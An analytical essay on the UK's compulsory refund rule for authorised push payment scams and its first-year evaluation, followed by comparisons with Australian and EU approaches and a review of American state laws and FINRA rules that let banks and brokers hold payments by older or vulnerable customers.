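From May 2019, many large banks followed a voluntary refund code, which covered around 90% of relevant transactions by 2022. Members refunded 68% of the money their customers lost to scams in 2023. Other firms refunded 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. A victim's chance of a refund therefore depended heavily on where they banked. The receiving bank, which had opened the scammer's account, generally paid nothing.

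The case for a compulsory rule was mainly about incentives. A bank can spot a scam more easily than its customer can, and losing £12,000 can ruin a household but not a bank. If banks bear the losses, they have a reason to spend on prevention until another pound spent prevents less than a pound of fraud.

Opponents predicted that customers would take less care once they knew the bank would pay. The excess and the standard of caution partly address that worry, but they do less to prevent false claims. Two friends could fake a sale, report it as a scam and split the refund, and a £100 excess wouldn't deter them.

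Banks could also respond by holding too many genuine payments. The regulator expected some of this, and estimated before the rule began that extra friction and delayed payments would cost consumers £6 million to £25 million a year.

Small payment firms feared a single large claim. The regulator had planned a refund limit of £415,000 but cut it to £85,000 in September 2024, weeks before the rule took effect. The Payments Association, a trade body, commented on the change in Tordera's *Faster Payments APP scams*, which acknowledges that it can't represent the views of all the association's members. Which? had urged the regulator not to give in to "industry pressure to weaken consumer protections".

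The lower limit of £85,000 affected few victims in the first year. More than 99% of refundable claims were for less than that, and the limit covered more than 95% of the money. Whether victims with larger losses got back more than £85,000 depended on their bank. Firms that had followed the old code refunded 37% of the amounts above the limit on average, but individual firms ranged from nearly all to nothing.

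### Losses in the first year

The best evidence on the rule's effects is the independent Frontier Economics evaluation of July 2026. The regulator required 23 firms to supply monthly figures on scams, claims and refunds. Frontier also interviewed 25 firms and other organisations, and collected 15 responses to a voluntary survey.

The evaluators dated each scam by when the customer paid, not by when the bank closed the claim. Some victims of recent scams hadn't yet noticed them, so the evaluators counted only losses reported within six months to compare recent and older scams fairly. They compared April to December 2023 with the twelve months from October 2024, leaving out the months between because firms were already preparing. They used a regression to adjust for the peak in losses every summer.

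On that basis, Faster Payments scam losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, after the rule. Losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, but rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly because of small purchase and advance fee scams.

Frontier acknowledges that it can't tell how much fraud there would have been without the rule, because the rule reached every firm at the same time and left no comparison group. Losses might otherwise have grown, which would make the 21% too low. Other changes might also have reduced fraud. The power to delay payments began three weeks after the refund rule, and the service that checks payees' names expanded in the same month. Frontier thinks the name checks had mostly had their effect earlier, because the largest banks had used them since 2020.

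The strongest sign that the rule mattered is that fraud fell most at the firms with the worst records. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. Among the five that had received the least, the largest cut was 23%, and some made none. This is the pattern one would expect if the rule worked, because the worst firms had the most to lose under it. Some of the difference would be expected even without the rule, because firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to look more normal in the next. This tendency could account for a good part of the smaller falls, but a fall of 94% is hard to explain that way.

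In interviews, one firm outside the old code said its chief executive had led a review after seeing how much it might have to refund, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". The firm added new machine-learning models and a system for holding and releasing risky payments, and its losses were around 50% below its forecast. Firms that had already been refunding a larger share of victims said the rule had sped up work they were planning anyway.

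By contrast, PYMNTS's *UK APP Fraud Jumps 19% as Scammers Abuse Online Platforms* reports UK Finance's finding that APP losses rose to £576.4 million in 2025. The figures differ mainly because UK Finance counts claims when banks close them. Refundee, a claims company, found that its clients took about 18 months on average to report an investment scam, so many of the investment losses in the 2025 figures probably date from before the rule. UK Finance also includes international payments and larger businesses. When Frontier counted its own data by claim date and left out investment scams, its results broadly matched UK Finance's.

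Reporting delays are a less convincing explanation for the rise in 2026. In the first half of that year, APP losses rose 22% on a year earlier to £316 million and cases rose 25% to 138,345, according to UK Finance figures in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). About 69% of those cases were purchase scams, which people usually notice within days or weeks. If purchase scams made up the same share of cases in early 2025 as they did over that whole year, their number rose by about a fifth. Frontier's data stop in September 2025, so they can't show whether the lower losses lasted.

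### Careless customers and false victims

Neither predicted abuse shows up clearly in the figures. Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer hadn't taken enough care, and 0.5% because they had established that the claim was false.

These percentages measure how often a firm could prove carelessness or dishonesty, so they are limited evidence of how often either occurred. Firms told Frontier that the standard of caution was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. A few suspected that false claims had risen but didn't have the evidence to reject them. Firms also differ widely in how they apply the standard, with one rejecting more than a quarter of its claims for lack of caution and others never using it.

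Customers' awareness of the rule is better evidence. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers had heard of the rule, and only half of scam victims asked for their money back. People who have never heard of the rule can't become careless because of it. A surge in careless or dishonest customers should also have increased the number of claims, but claims fell at first. The *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator* reports 126,000 claims between October 2024 and June 2025, around 15% fewer than in the same months a year earlier.

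This reassurance may not last, because more people will probably learn about the rule as victims get refunds and tell their friends. The later rise in purchase scams is consistent with people taking more chances on small purchases, but equally consistent with more fake adverts, and nobody has yet separated the two explanations. Online platforms were the source of 58% of cases in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter.

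### Scams the rule doesn't cover

A rule that makes banks pay for some scams gives them less reason to worry about the others, and it gives criminals a reason to switch to payment routes the rule doesn't cover. Losses from international APP scams on personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several years of little change. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from around £59 million to £153 million.

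It isn't clear how much of this the refund rule caused. Cryptocurrency losses had been climbing since the spring of 2023, well before the rule, and the market-wide figure is an estimate from 13 firms that handle 56% of Faster Payments. The timing fits the rule better for international payments. Most of the people Frontier interviewed thought criminals had moved at least some of their activity, and some firms admitted that work on covered scams had taken staff and money away from other kinds of fraud. Which? also points to a sharp rise in scam transfers between accounts at the same bank, which the rule doesn't cover either.

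The delay power has some of the same gaps, since it doesn't cover payments abroad. If a coached customer wants to send money to Dubai, the bank wouldn't owe a refund under the rule and has no statutory power to delay the payment, so it must rely on its own contract terms. Some firms have done so. One told Frontier that it had resisted blunt limits on cryptocurrency and international payments but introduced them because the risks kept growing. These limits stop scams, but they also block customers who know exactly what they are buying, without anyone checking with them first.

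### Whether the benefits exceeded the costs

Firms refunded 65% of scam losses, up from 54%, which was worth £39 million a year to victims. Scam losses also fell by £73 million, which saved victims the £34 million (46%) that firms wouldn't previously have refunded. Firms paid out about as much in total as before, because they refunded a larger share of smaller losses.

The cost of preventing fraud and handling claims did go up. Frontier estimates the increase at £44 million to £56 million a year, including £31 million to £42 million for detection and prevention. These figures are rough because firms found it hard to say which spending they would have made anyway. Subtracting the total increase from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year.

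That result depends on what else is counted. Frontier adds £18 million for scams that victims are slow to report, assuming that these fell as much as the others. If the rule also caused the whole £39 million rise in international scams, the net effect is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier still thinks the true figure is positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule and because a refund doesn't undo the shame and anxiety of being scammed. Both points are reasonable, but Frontier doesn't quantify either.

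Individual firms' results differed widely from the averages. Annual refund costs fell by £14 million at one firm and rose by £18 million at another. Most firms' costs fell, or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but a small group had larger increases, including one equal to 2.6% of revenue. Frontier found no clear evidence that the rule had driven firms out of the market, though one year is a short time to look for such an effect.

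### Why the refund rate is 65%, 88% or 97%

The refund rate on the Payment Systems Regulator's public dashboard (2026) is much higher than the one in the evaluation. According to the dashboard, firms returned 88% of the money lost, or £316 million, between October 2024 and March 2026. Refunds reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest quarterly total since the rule began, and firms rejected about 2% of that quarter's claims because the customer had not been cautious enough.

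The two rates have different denominators. The dashboard counts only claims that the sending firm has judged refundable. Frontier's 65% is the share refunded of the value of all the confirmed scams in its data. For most firms, these include payments that the rule leaves out, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges, and losses that the firm refused to refund because the customer had been careless. If both rates covered the same scams, about a quarter of the money lost would fall outside the dashboard's total. The 65% is more relevant to someone who has just lost money and doesn't know whether the rule covers them.

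The Payment Systems Regulator gives an even higher rate in its response to the evaluation, saying that firms now refund 97% of claims within the rule's scope. It doesn't explain the calculation. The dashboard's 88% is a share of the total lost, which includes money that firms don't have to repay, such as the excess and amounts over £85,000. Excluding that money would raise the rate, and the regulator may have reached 97% by doing something similar.

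Every version relies on the sending firm to classify its own claims. Customers made around 438,300 claims over the 18 months, and firms judged about 301,500 of them refundable. Many of the rest will have been ordinary disputes with traders. But a firm that wrongly labels a scam as a dispute avoids the refund without lowering its published rate, and the regulator has no data from receiving firms to check the labels against. Complaints to the ombudsman offer a partial check. They equalled 1% or 2% of claims at most firms, but between 4% and 13% at four firms outside the old code.

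Refunds still vary widely between firms. After the rule began, firms that had followed the voluntary code refunded between 48% and 94% of losses, and the others between 21% and 45%. That gap comes partly from how firms record claims and partly from real differences in treatment. Firms classed between 2% and 38% of claimants as vulnerable, and it's hard to believe that their customers differ that much.

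### More frozen payments, and no count of them

Firms agree that they now interrupt more payments. One firm outside the old code told Frontier that it had asked customers "tons more questions" and "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Others said they paused payments, asked for more proof and checked large or new transfers more closely.

Most firms said they aimed these checks at riskier payments and customers. One firm focuses on people it thinks are likely to be scammed, including "the elderly with a lot of balance in their account". This makes financial sense for a firm that has to refund large losses, but age and a large balance are much better reasons for a phone call than for a long hold.

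A bank may owe a business customer a refund if it lets through a payment to a fake supplier. But businesses can't easily postpone payroll, so the bank may lose the customer if it delays a genuine payment.

The Financial Ombudsman Service reported relatively few complaints about delays, and some customers who complained about the checks later accepted that the bank was acting in their interests. This is mildly encouraging, but few people would go to an ombudsman over a payment that arrived three hours late, and the awards are small when they do. Customers who gave up on a purchase may never have thought of complaining.

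Frontier's estimate of the net benefit, £17 million to £29 million, excludes the cost of friction because firms gave it no comparable figures on hold rates, false positives, payment times or the number of legitimate payments delayed. Subtracting the regulator's earlier forecast of that cost, £6 million to £25 million, would leave anything from a loss of £8 million to a gain of £23 million.

A rough calculation shows how much the missing figures matter. Frontier estimates that there were about 34,800 fewer scams a year. Suppose that holds caused that entire fall, that each hold on a scam had a 40% chance of working, and that banks stopped 19 genuine payments for every scam, as in the illustrative model. Banks would then have held about 1.65 million genuine payments a year. If each hold cost the customer £20, the total would be £33 million, more than the whole net benefit. If a quick phone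 call kept the cost to £5, the total would be about £8 million. Holds were certainly not the only cause, since firms also closed scammers' accounts and improved their warnings, so the real number of genuine payments held should be lower. But the available evidence doesn't show whether the rule only made banks better at finding scams or also made them much too ready to stop genuine payments.

### What the regulator may change

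The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027, with any changes taking effect within six months of the decision. The regulator plans to cover claims that firms can't settle within 35 business days, and the treatment of "returns from investment", meaning money that a fake investment scheme has paid back to its victim. It will also consider clearer guidance on the standard of caution, civil disputes and transfers between a customer's own accounts.

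The regulator has also been discussing the 13-month limit on claims with firms and consumer groups. The limit couldn't affect anyone during the year Frontier studied, because 13 months hadn't yet passed, but it will matter more from now on. If investment victims take 18 months on average to report a scam, many will miss the deadline, and they tend to be the people who have lost the most. That average comes from 594 cases Refundee handled itself, so it may not be typical.

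Payment holds aren't on the published list of topics, but the consultation will cover changes to the data that firms must report. That would be an obvious place to ask how many payments firms hold, for how long, and how many turn out to be genuine. Some of this information should already exist, because the Financial Conduct Authority tells firms to keep records of the delays they make under the four-day power.

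Banks mainly want the regulator to look beyond banks. UK Finance accepts that refunds help victims but argues that they aren't stopping the fraud. It wants Ofcom, the communications regulator, to put tougher duties on the largest online platforms, and it proposes that technology and telecoms companies help pay for prevention. The industry is partly asking others to share its bill, but incentives are a reason to support the proposal. A platform that earns money from a fake advert and bears none of the loss has little financial reason to take it down quickly.

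### How Australia and the EU place the loss

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, passed in February 2025, makes compensation depend on fault. Banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms will have to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with fines of around A$50 million for serious failures. A victim can claim from a company that didn't take those steps, and several companies can share the cost. Singapore also makes compensation for some phishing losses depend on whether a firm failed in a specific duty.

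Under the Australian approach, the camper van buyer might recover money from the website that carried the advert, which he can't do under the British refund rule. But if every company had taken reasonable steps, he would bear the whole £12,000 loss. He would also have to argue about systems he can't see, although an independent complaints body would help. If a company disrupts a suspected scam in good faith, the law protects it for up to 28 days while it investigates, far longer than Britain's four business days. The duties apply only once ministers have designated an industry, and the Treasury was still consulting on the designations and detailed codes at the end of 2025.

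The EU has chosen something in between. Negotiators for its parliament and member states agreed the outline of a new Payment Services Regulation on 27 November 2025. Under that agreement, a bank must refund a customer tricked by a fraudster posing as the bank, provided the customer reports the fraud to the police. For other scams, the bank is liable if it lacked proper fraud prevention. A platform that leaves fraudulent content up after being told about it must compensate the banks that refunded the victims. The regulation gives firms well over a year to prepare, so these duties don't yet apply in December 2026.

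The camper van buyer would get no automatic refund under the EU's rule, because the scammer posed as a seller. Mrs Philipp wouldn't have got one either, because her scammer claimed to work for a regulator rather than her bank.

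## American state laws that let banks hold older customers' payments

Most American states have passed laws that let a bank hold a payment by an older or vulnerable customer, often for weeks, and protect the bank from lawsuits for doing so. The United States has no national equivalent of Britain's refund rule or its power to delay a payment for four days.

### The legal risk of stopping a payment

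The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the main federal law on consumers' electronic payments, puts most of the loss on the bank when a thief takes money from an account. If a scammer persuades the customer to send the money, the customer has usually authorised the payment and bears the loss.

Stopping the payment can also cost the bank money. The Act makes a bank liable for damage caused by failing to make a transfer that the customer properly ordered under the account's terms. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted at least in part, makes a bank liable for losses caused by wrongly refusing a cheque. In *State 'Hold' Laws and Elder Financial Exploitation Prevention*, a survey by the American Bankers Association's charitable foundation, Laurel Sykes, the chief risk officer of a Californian bank, mentions this second liability as a risk of freezing money over suspected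 fraud.

A bank takes less legal risk when it delays a wire transfer. Under the Code, a bank doesn't have to accept a wire order unless it has expressly agreed to, and if it breaks that agreement it normally owes only expenses and interest. A bank's contract could also let it stop suspicious payments, as Barclays's did. But a bank has little reason to risk even a weak lawsuit to prevent a loss that falls on the customer.

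Leslie Fumega, who was 79, lost $165,000 in this gap, according to *New Laws Allow Banks to Intervene*, published by AARP, an organisation for older Americans. A man claiming to be an FBI agent told her that thieves had stolen her identity and that her accounts were in danger. Over six weeks she withdrew $10,000 to $20,000 in cash at a time from several branches of her bank and posted it to addresses he gave her. When she told her daughters, they convinced her it was a scam, but the money was gone.

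Both British rules apply to electronic payments, so neither would have covered her withdrawals. American hold laws can cover cash, which matters because many suspicious transactions begin at a counter, as the Vermont Department of Financial Regulation's *Act No. 23 Section 17 Report on Suspicious Transaction Holds* (2026) notes.

### How a hold works in Georgia

Georgia's law took effect on 1 July 2026. The Georgia Department of Banking and Finance's *Financial Institution Transaction Hold Authority* quotes it section by section, with the department's notes.

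The law covers anyone aged 65 or over, and younger adults who have dementia or Alzheimer's disease or are mentally or physically incapacitated. A bank can hold a transaction on such a person's account, on an account that names them as a beneficiary, or on the account of the person it suspects of exploiting them. That last option could let a bank stop a scammer from withdrawing money that has already arrived.

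"Financial exploitation" includes wrongly taking someone's money and using deception, intimidation or undue influence to get control of it. The definition covers threats by a partner or carer, which the British delay power may not. It wouldn't cover the man with dementia who keeps paying an honest roofer, because nobody is exploiting him.

The bank needs "reasonable cause to suspect" that the transaction "may involve, facilitate, result in, or contribute to" exploitation. This standard is easy to meet, because the bank only has to suspect that exploitation is possible. Minnesota and Utah require a reasonable belief that the payment *will* result in exploitation. In Georgia, a bank can also base a hold on information from the police or the state's Department of Human Services.

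Georgia's law doesn't mention fraud software, but for every hold the bank must record the facts and circumstances that caused "the employee" to suspect exploitation. The drafters therefore seem to have assumed that a person would form the suspicion. A high risk score could prompt an employee to look at a payment and call the customer. If the record contained only the score, the bank would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care, and its protection from lawsuits depends on that.

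Suppose the camper van buyer is 66, lives in Georgia and orders a $15,000 wire transfer on a Monday. An employee suspects exploitation and holds it. The bank must already have trained its staff and put its procedures for reviewing suspected exploitation in writing, and it must now start a review. It has until Thursday to send a written notice, with its reasons, to everyone authorised to use the account and to any trusted contact. If another buyer is coming for the van at six on Monday evening, the notice may not arrive until three days later.

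The hold expires on the fifteenth business day, which is the Monday three weeks later if there are no public holidays. The bank can extend it by up to 15 more business days if its review still supports a reasonable belief that the transaction may involve exploitation. The hold can therefore last up to six weeks, while a British bank has to pay or refuse by the end of the fourth business day.

Another clause treats the bank as not having received the payment order until it lifts the hold. This is probably because deadlines for wire transfers are counted from the order, and under the Uniform Commercial Code an order that the bank hasn't accepted normally lapses after five business days. Without this clause, the order could lapse during a three-week hold.

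The hold applies only to the suspicious transaction, so the buyer can still pay his rent from the same account. He can't end the hold by insisting that he wants the van. The bank may lift it after talking to him or his trusted contact. A court may shorten or extend it, but few people would go to court over a $15,000 van. According to the regulator, the customer doesn't have to agree with the outcome of the review, and the bank can decline the transaction if the evidence of exploitation is conclusive.

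The sections on holds don't require the bank to report its suspicion to anyone outside the bank. The regulator suggests that banks' policies require managers to contact the police and adult protective services, the public agencies that investigate the abuse of vulnerable adults. It also suggests filing a confidential report with the federal financial crime agency where appropriate.

A trusted contact is an adult the customer has named for the bank to call about possible exploitation. The contact gets no power over the account and doesn't have to agree to the role. When the bank calls, it can choose to say only that it suspects exploitation. A customer can name a contact before turning 65, but the bank may not call that person until the law covers the customer because of age or disability.

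### Immunity for holding, and for doing nothing

Georgia gives a bank immunity from civil, criminal and administrative liability for a hold if it acts in good faith and takes reasonable care to comply with the law. If the van buyer's payment was genuine and the bank was careful but wrong, he has no claim for the lost van. The hold provisions also don't require the bank to cover his late fees and interest, as a British bank would have to.

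A separate clause gives even stronger protection to a bank that doesn't place a hold. The bank loses this protection only if employees actually knew about the exploitation and acted with malicious purpose. Read literally, the clause would protect the bank even if a clerk knew that a scammer was emptying a customer's account and didn't bother to intervene.

These laws give a bank very little financial reason to hold a payment, because they lower the cost of a hold but still leave the customer to bear the loss from a missed scam. Prentiss Cox, a law professor who advises AARP, points out that the laws allow banks to hold suspicious payments but don't require it.

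There is a reasonable argument for protecting banks from lawsuits over payments they didn't hold. Once a bank has the power to stop scams, every victim can argue that it should have used that power, and a bank facing those lawsuits might hold any slightly odd payment by an older customer. But this argument only supports protecting a bank that decided honestly and carefully to let the payment through. Colorado's law sets roughly that limit by giving a bank immunity for failing to hold a payment only if it acted in good faith and with reasonable care.

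Even that immunity was controversial. According to Citizen Portal, Representative Garcia proposed an amendment in the Colorado House to remove the immunity for banks that let a fraudulent payment through, saying the immunity "completely negates the protection" the bill was meant to provide. Supporters answered that it was narrow and protected employees who acted in good faith. The amendment failed on 3 March 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vulnerable Adult Financial Exploitation Banking* (2026), and the bill later passed the Senate 34–0.

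California's legislature took the opposite approach in 2024, passing a bill that could have made a bank liable if it reasonably suspected financial abuse and didn't pause the transaction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### Four new laws compared

Hold laws in Maryland, North Carolina and Colorado also took effect in 2026. The table draws on the Maryland General Assembly's *Vulnerable Adult Banking Protection Act* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly's *Adults' Security and Safeguards from Exploitation in Transactions Act* (2026) and, for North Carolina, a summary by the law firm Moore & Van Allen.

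| State | Who is covered | Length of hold | Whom the bank must tell | What ends it early | Who is immune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia (July 2026) | 65 and over, or disabled | 15 business days, plus up to 15 more | Account parties and any trusted contact, within 3 business days | The bank's decision or a court order | Bank and staff, for holding and for not holding |
| North Carolina (July 2026) | Older or disabled | 30 business days, plus up to 30 more | Police and protective services, under an earlier reporting law; telling a trusted contact is optional | The bank's finding that exploitation is unlikely, or a court order | Bank and staff, if they act in good faith and with reasonable care |
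| Maryland (October 2026) | 65 and over, or vulnerable | 15 business days, up to 25 in total | Account parties, plus protective services, police or a prosecutor, within 4 business days | The bank's finding of no exploitation, or an order from a public agency or court | Bank, for notices, delays and refusals |
| Colorado (August 2026) | 70 and over, or vulnerable | 90 days, plus up to 90 more during an official investigation | Account parties, plus police or protective services, within 2 business days | A finding of no exploitation by the bank or investigators, or a court order | Bank and staff, for holding and for not holding |

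In all four states, customers who still want to make the payment can end a hold only by persuading the bank, the investigators or a judge.

Maryland's law gives banks immunity for holding or refusing a payment but not for letting one through. The lack of immunity doesn't create a duty to act, so a victim would still need some other legal basis to sue. Maryland also lets a bank refuse a payment outright on the same evidence that would justify a delay, which is a reasonable belief that the payment *may* result in exploitation. An immediate refusal stops the payment without the time a delay would give the bank to find out whether it is right.

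Colorado lets banks hold a payment for up to 180 days, longer than any fixed limit in *Financial Institution Transaction Holds*, the Federal Trade Commission's October 2024 comparison of 24 states' laws. If the police or the county agency haven't reported their findings before the limit expires, the bank may refuse the payment, so an investigator's backlog could permanently stop a genuine payment. This is a realistic worry, since a bank employee in Montana told the ABA Foundation that one investigator there may cover as many as 14 counties.

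Before the Colorado law, practice varied between institutions, according to a credit union's fraud officer in KUNC's *Bill to protect seniors from scammers moves forward at the statehouse* (2026). The law gives every bank and credit union the same power to hold payments, but each institution still decides whether to use it. Staff must report suspected exploitation.

### How many states have such laws

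The Vermont regulator counted at least 26 states with hold laws in January 2026. Adding Georgia, North Carolina, Maryland and Colorado brings the total to at least 30. The Motley Fool's *New Federal Bill Would Protect Against Elder Financial Fraud* lists 33, including Oklahoma, South Dakota and Vermont.

The laws differ on almost every point. In the FTC's comparison, Tennessee and Washington allow an initial hold of five business days for most payments, Connecticut allows seven and an extension of up to 45 more, and Alabama and Arkansas set no end date if the bank remains suspicious. Rhode Island and Texas require a hold if the police request one, and Minnesota requires the bank to tell customers of their right to appeal.

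Tennessee's rule gives the customer the most say. The hold ends if the customer still asks for the payment after the bank has warned them of the risk, though the bank can extend it if it reasonably believes it needs more time. Apart from that extension, the rule is close to soft paternalism. Its weakness is that a victim coached by a scammer would also ask for the payment. Fumega probably would have, since she went on withdrawing cash for six weeks.

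### What bankers say about the laws

The best-known evidence on how banks use these laws is the ABA Foundation's survey, published in March 2025. In September and October 2024, 158 banks responded. These banks held 71% of the industry's deposit accounts, although just over half were small banks with assets below $1 billion.

Of these banks, 54.4% did business in at least one state with a hold law. Of the 84 banks that answered the next question, half had used the law to delay, refuse or hold a transaction. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Foundation releases report on state hold laws* (2025) gives the share as 54.5%, which differs from the survey's own figure.

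Even the 42 banks didn't use the power much. Seventeen said they used it rarely, eight about once a month, ten a few times a month, and five weekly or daily. Almost a fifth reported an average hold of five days. Just over half wanted to be allowed to hold payments for longer than their state permitted, most often for 30 days.

Forty-three per cent of the 42 respondents said the law had been useful in preventing exploitation, and a third said it was too early to tell. One wrote that the law can be very effective "when a client understands and agrees they are a victim". That is probably true, but a customer who agrees can cancel the payment, so the comment doesn't show how much a hold achieves when the customer disagrees.

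The survey doesn't report how many held payments banks released or refused, how many payments customers cancelled, or how many of the held payments were genuine. It therefore can't be used to estimate how many genuine payments American banks stop for every scam. It includes individual stories instead, such as one from a New Hampshire bank officer who said the state's law had helped save a client from losing $30,000.

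Customers' reactions offer only a hint of whether the holds were justified. Of the 42 banks, 45% reported negative reactions and 17% positive ones, and banks could choose more than one answer. Seven banks said that customers had closed their accounts after a delay, and no more than two said that anyone had challenged a hold in court. Some of the angry customers will have been right to object, but others will have been scam victims who still believed the scammer. One bank's fraud analyst suggested this by saying that reactions often improve later.

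This account comes from the industry itself. Bank of America, Citi and JPMorgan Chase sponsored the survey, whose recommendations include longer holds and stronger legal protection for banks. In *Testimony of Sam Kunjukunju*, Kunjukunju (2026) asked a Senate committee, on behalf of the American Bankers Association, for a federal hold standard with "an appropriate safe harbor", meaning protection from lawsuits. The survey answers may still be true, but bankers who want a wider power have little reason to collect evidence of the payments they wrongly stopped.

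Bankers also complained that protective services rarely told them the outcome of a report. A bank might therefore have to decide about a held payment without knowing what the investigators had found. In Vermont, an assessment can take up to ten days. One survey respondent warned that states requiring banks to report suspected exploitation should prepare for more reports. The ABA Foundation adds that protective services may not have the resources to investigate within the time limits on holds. If so, longer holds would partly make up for a shortage of investigators by making customers wait longer.

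### Whether age should decide who is covered

Supporters of an age limit can point to how much older people lose. Kunjukunju cites FBI figures showing that reported losses among people aged 60 and over rose nearly 60% between 2024 and 2025, while their complaints rose 37%. The FTC estimated that older Americans might have lost as much as $81.5 billion in 2024, after allowing for unreported cases.

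Vermonters made 937 complaints to the FBI about online fraud in 2024 and reported losses of $11.3 million, according to the state's regulator. People who gave their age as 60 or over made 243 of those complaints and lost $4.2 million. They lost about $17,300 per complaint, compared with about $10,200 for everyone else. But a law that covered only people aged 60 or over would not have applied to nearly two-thirds of the reported losses. These are small numbers, and some older people may not have given their age.

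Supporters also argue that dementia becomes more common with age and that retired people have fewer working years left to earn back lost savings. An age limit is easy to apply because a clerk can see a customer's date of birth on the screen but can't diagnose memory loss.

The objection is that these reasons describe a group, but the hold affects one person. In Georgia, a bank may stop a competent 66-year-old's payment for six weeks on a suspicion that wouldn't allow a statutory hold on a 64-year-old's. The age limit hurts the 64-year-old too. If both believe the same fake FBI agent, the bank has legal protection only for stopping the older customer's payment. The limit looks more arbitrary because it varies by state: 60 in Connecticut, 62 in Delaware, 65 in Georgia and 70 in Colorado.

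Age alone doesn't justify a hold under these laws. The bank also needs grounds to suspect exploitation, so the competent 66-year-old who buys an ordinary camper van shouldn't have the payment held. That answers part of the objection, but age may still affect whether the bank becomes suspicious. A clerk who has just been trained on elder fraud may see a warning sign in a purchase that would look ordinary if a 40-year-old made it.

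Vermont's regulator recommended having no age limit. It argued that anyone can fall for a scam, and that among people who gave their age, those under 50 made most of the complaints about investment, employment and non-delivery scams. It wanted banks to look at the customer's behaviour and the transaction, because focusing on certain kinds of customer could make holds arbitrary or biased and let other suspicious payments through. Michigan's law already covers customers of any age who are being exploited through deception, manipulation, coercion or similar means. It allows a hold of up to ten business days unless the account agreement sets a different period.

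Vermont's argument is convincing for deception. A false belief about who owns the receiving account is the same problem at 30 as at 80, and a hold can correct it in the same way. Age is more relevant to incapacity, but most of these laws already cover vulnerable or disabled adults of any age, so an age threshold mainly adds older people who are able to decide for themselves.

The best remaining reason for an age limit is that it restricts a power with few other limits. Extending Georgia's law to every adult would let banks hold anyone's payment for six weeks with little risk of having to pay for a mistake. A wider law would need shorter holds and some compensation for wrong ones. The Vermont regulator suggested that customers might deserve redress if a bank holds a genuine payment for an extended period, but it also recommended that holds last at least 15 days.

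### When the suspect is a relative or carer

Bank staff face a different problem in deciding whom to tell about a hold when the suspected exploiter is close to the customer. For example, a son with a power of attorney, which lets him manage his mother's money, might order a transfer of $20,000 from her account to his own. He is authorised to use the account, so he would normally receive notice of the hold. He may also be her trusted contact.

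All four of the new laws make an exception to the notice requirement for people involved in the exploitation, but its strength varies. In Georgia, a bank doesn't have to notify anyone it *reasonably believes* is involved. In Maryland, a bank may not notify anyone it reasonably believes *or suspects* is involved. Maryland's rule is safer for a mother whose son is stealing from her, because a bank will often suspect him long before it has solid grounds to believe he is stealing. In Georgia, a bank with only a vague worry about him would apparently have to write to him and give its reasons.

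Even if the bank leaves the son out, he may learn of its suspicion. His mother is still entitled to the notice, and he will see it if he opens her post or reads her email. A bank that suspects someone in the customer's home should speak to her alone, ideally at the branch, before it sends anything in writing.

A dishonest trusted contact could also take advantage of the customer, Paul Benda of the American Bankers Association told AARP. Vermont's regulator said that a contact might stand to gain from the suspicious transaction, and that a recent change of contact may itself be a warning sign. The risk is greater where the bank can choose someone the customer never named. In Maryland, a "trusted contact" includes a close relative who the bank reasonably believes is closely associated with the customer. A daughter who expects to inherit, for example, might readily agree that her mother's gift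 to a new partner looks suspicious.

Suspicion can also fall on an honest relative. A daughter who pays her mother's care home from her mother's account may look much like a thief to someone who sees only the transfers. If the bank holds a payment and doesn't notify her because it suspects her, she may learn about it only when the care home asks for its money. North Carolina's law also lets a bank refuse instructions given under a power of attorney, which could stop an abusive relative but could also prevent an honest one from paying the bills.

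The exceptions work only if the bank suspects the right person. A woman of 72 might decide to leave a controlling husband and move her savings from their joint account to a friend's. The bank might see a large transfer to a new payee and suspect that a stranger is scamming her. If it holds the payment, the laws in Georgia, Maryland and Colorado require it to write to everyone authorised to use the account, including her husband, because it doesn't suspect him. The bank can avoid this only by talking to her privately before it decides whether to hold the payment.

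## American brokers: from holds for older investors to holds for everyone

American banks depend on state hold laws that differ on almost every point, but brokers have had one national rule since 2018. It lets firms hold the money of older and vulnerable customers. The rule comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. In August 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let those holds last much longer and to add a short hold for customers of any age.

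### What Rule 2165 allows

Rule 2165 covers everyone aged 65 or over, and any younger adult who the firm reasonably believes has a mental or physical impairment that leaves them unable to protect their own interests. The impairment can be temporary. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) gives addiction and short-term illness as examples, so a firm could probably use the rule for a 40-year-old in a manic episode.

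The firm can hold a withdrawal or a securities order if it reasonably believes that someone has financially exploited the customer, is doing so or will try to. The rule defines exploitation much as Georgia's law does, so it covers a son who bullies his mother into a transfer but not the man with dementia who keeps paying an honest roofer. FINRA has considered letting firms act on impairment alone, but said it had received too few comments to decide.

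Only someone in a supervisory, compliance or legal role can place a hold, so the customer's own broker has to report the concern to one of them. The firm must immediately start an internal review of the facts. Within two business days it must tell everyone authorised to trade on the account, and any trusted contact, except anyone it believes is involved. The hold lasts up to 15 business days, and the firm can add ten more if its review supports the original belief. It can add another 30, for a total of 55 business days (11 weeks), if it has reported the matter to a state regulator, a state agency such as adult protective services, or a court. A phone call from a state agency is enough to extend the hold further.

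For the first 25 days, the firm checks its own suspicion. The 30-day extension requires a report to an outsider, but the outsider doesn't have to agree with it.

FINRA calls the rule a safe harbour, though it is narrower than the immunity that many states give banks. If a firm follows the rule, FINRA won't discipline it under three others, which cover fair dealing, misuse of customers' assets and account transfers. Customers can still sue, so any protection from lawsuits has to come from state law. The rule also doesn't require firms to hold anything.

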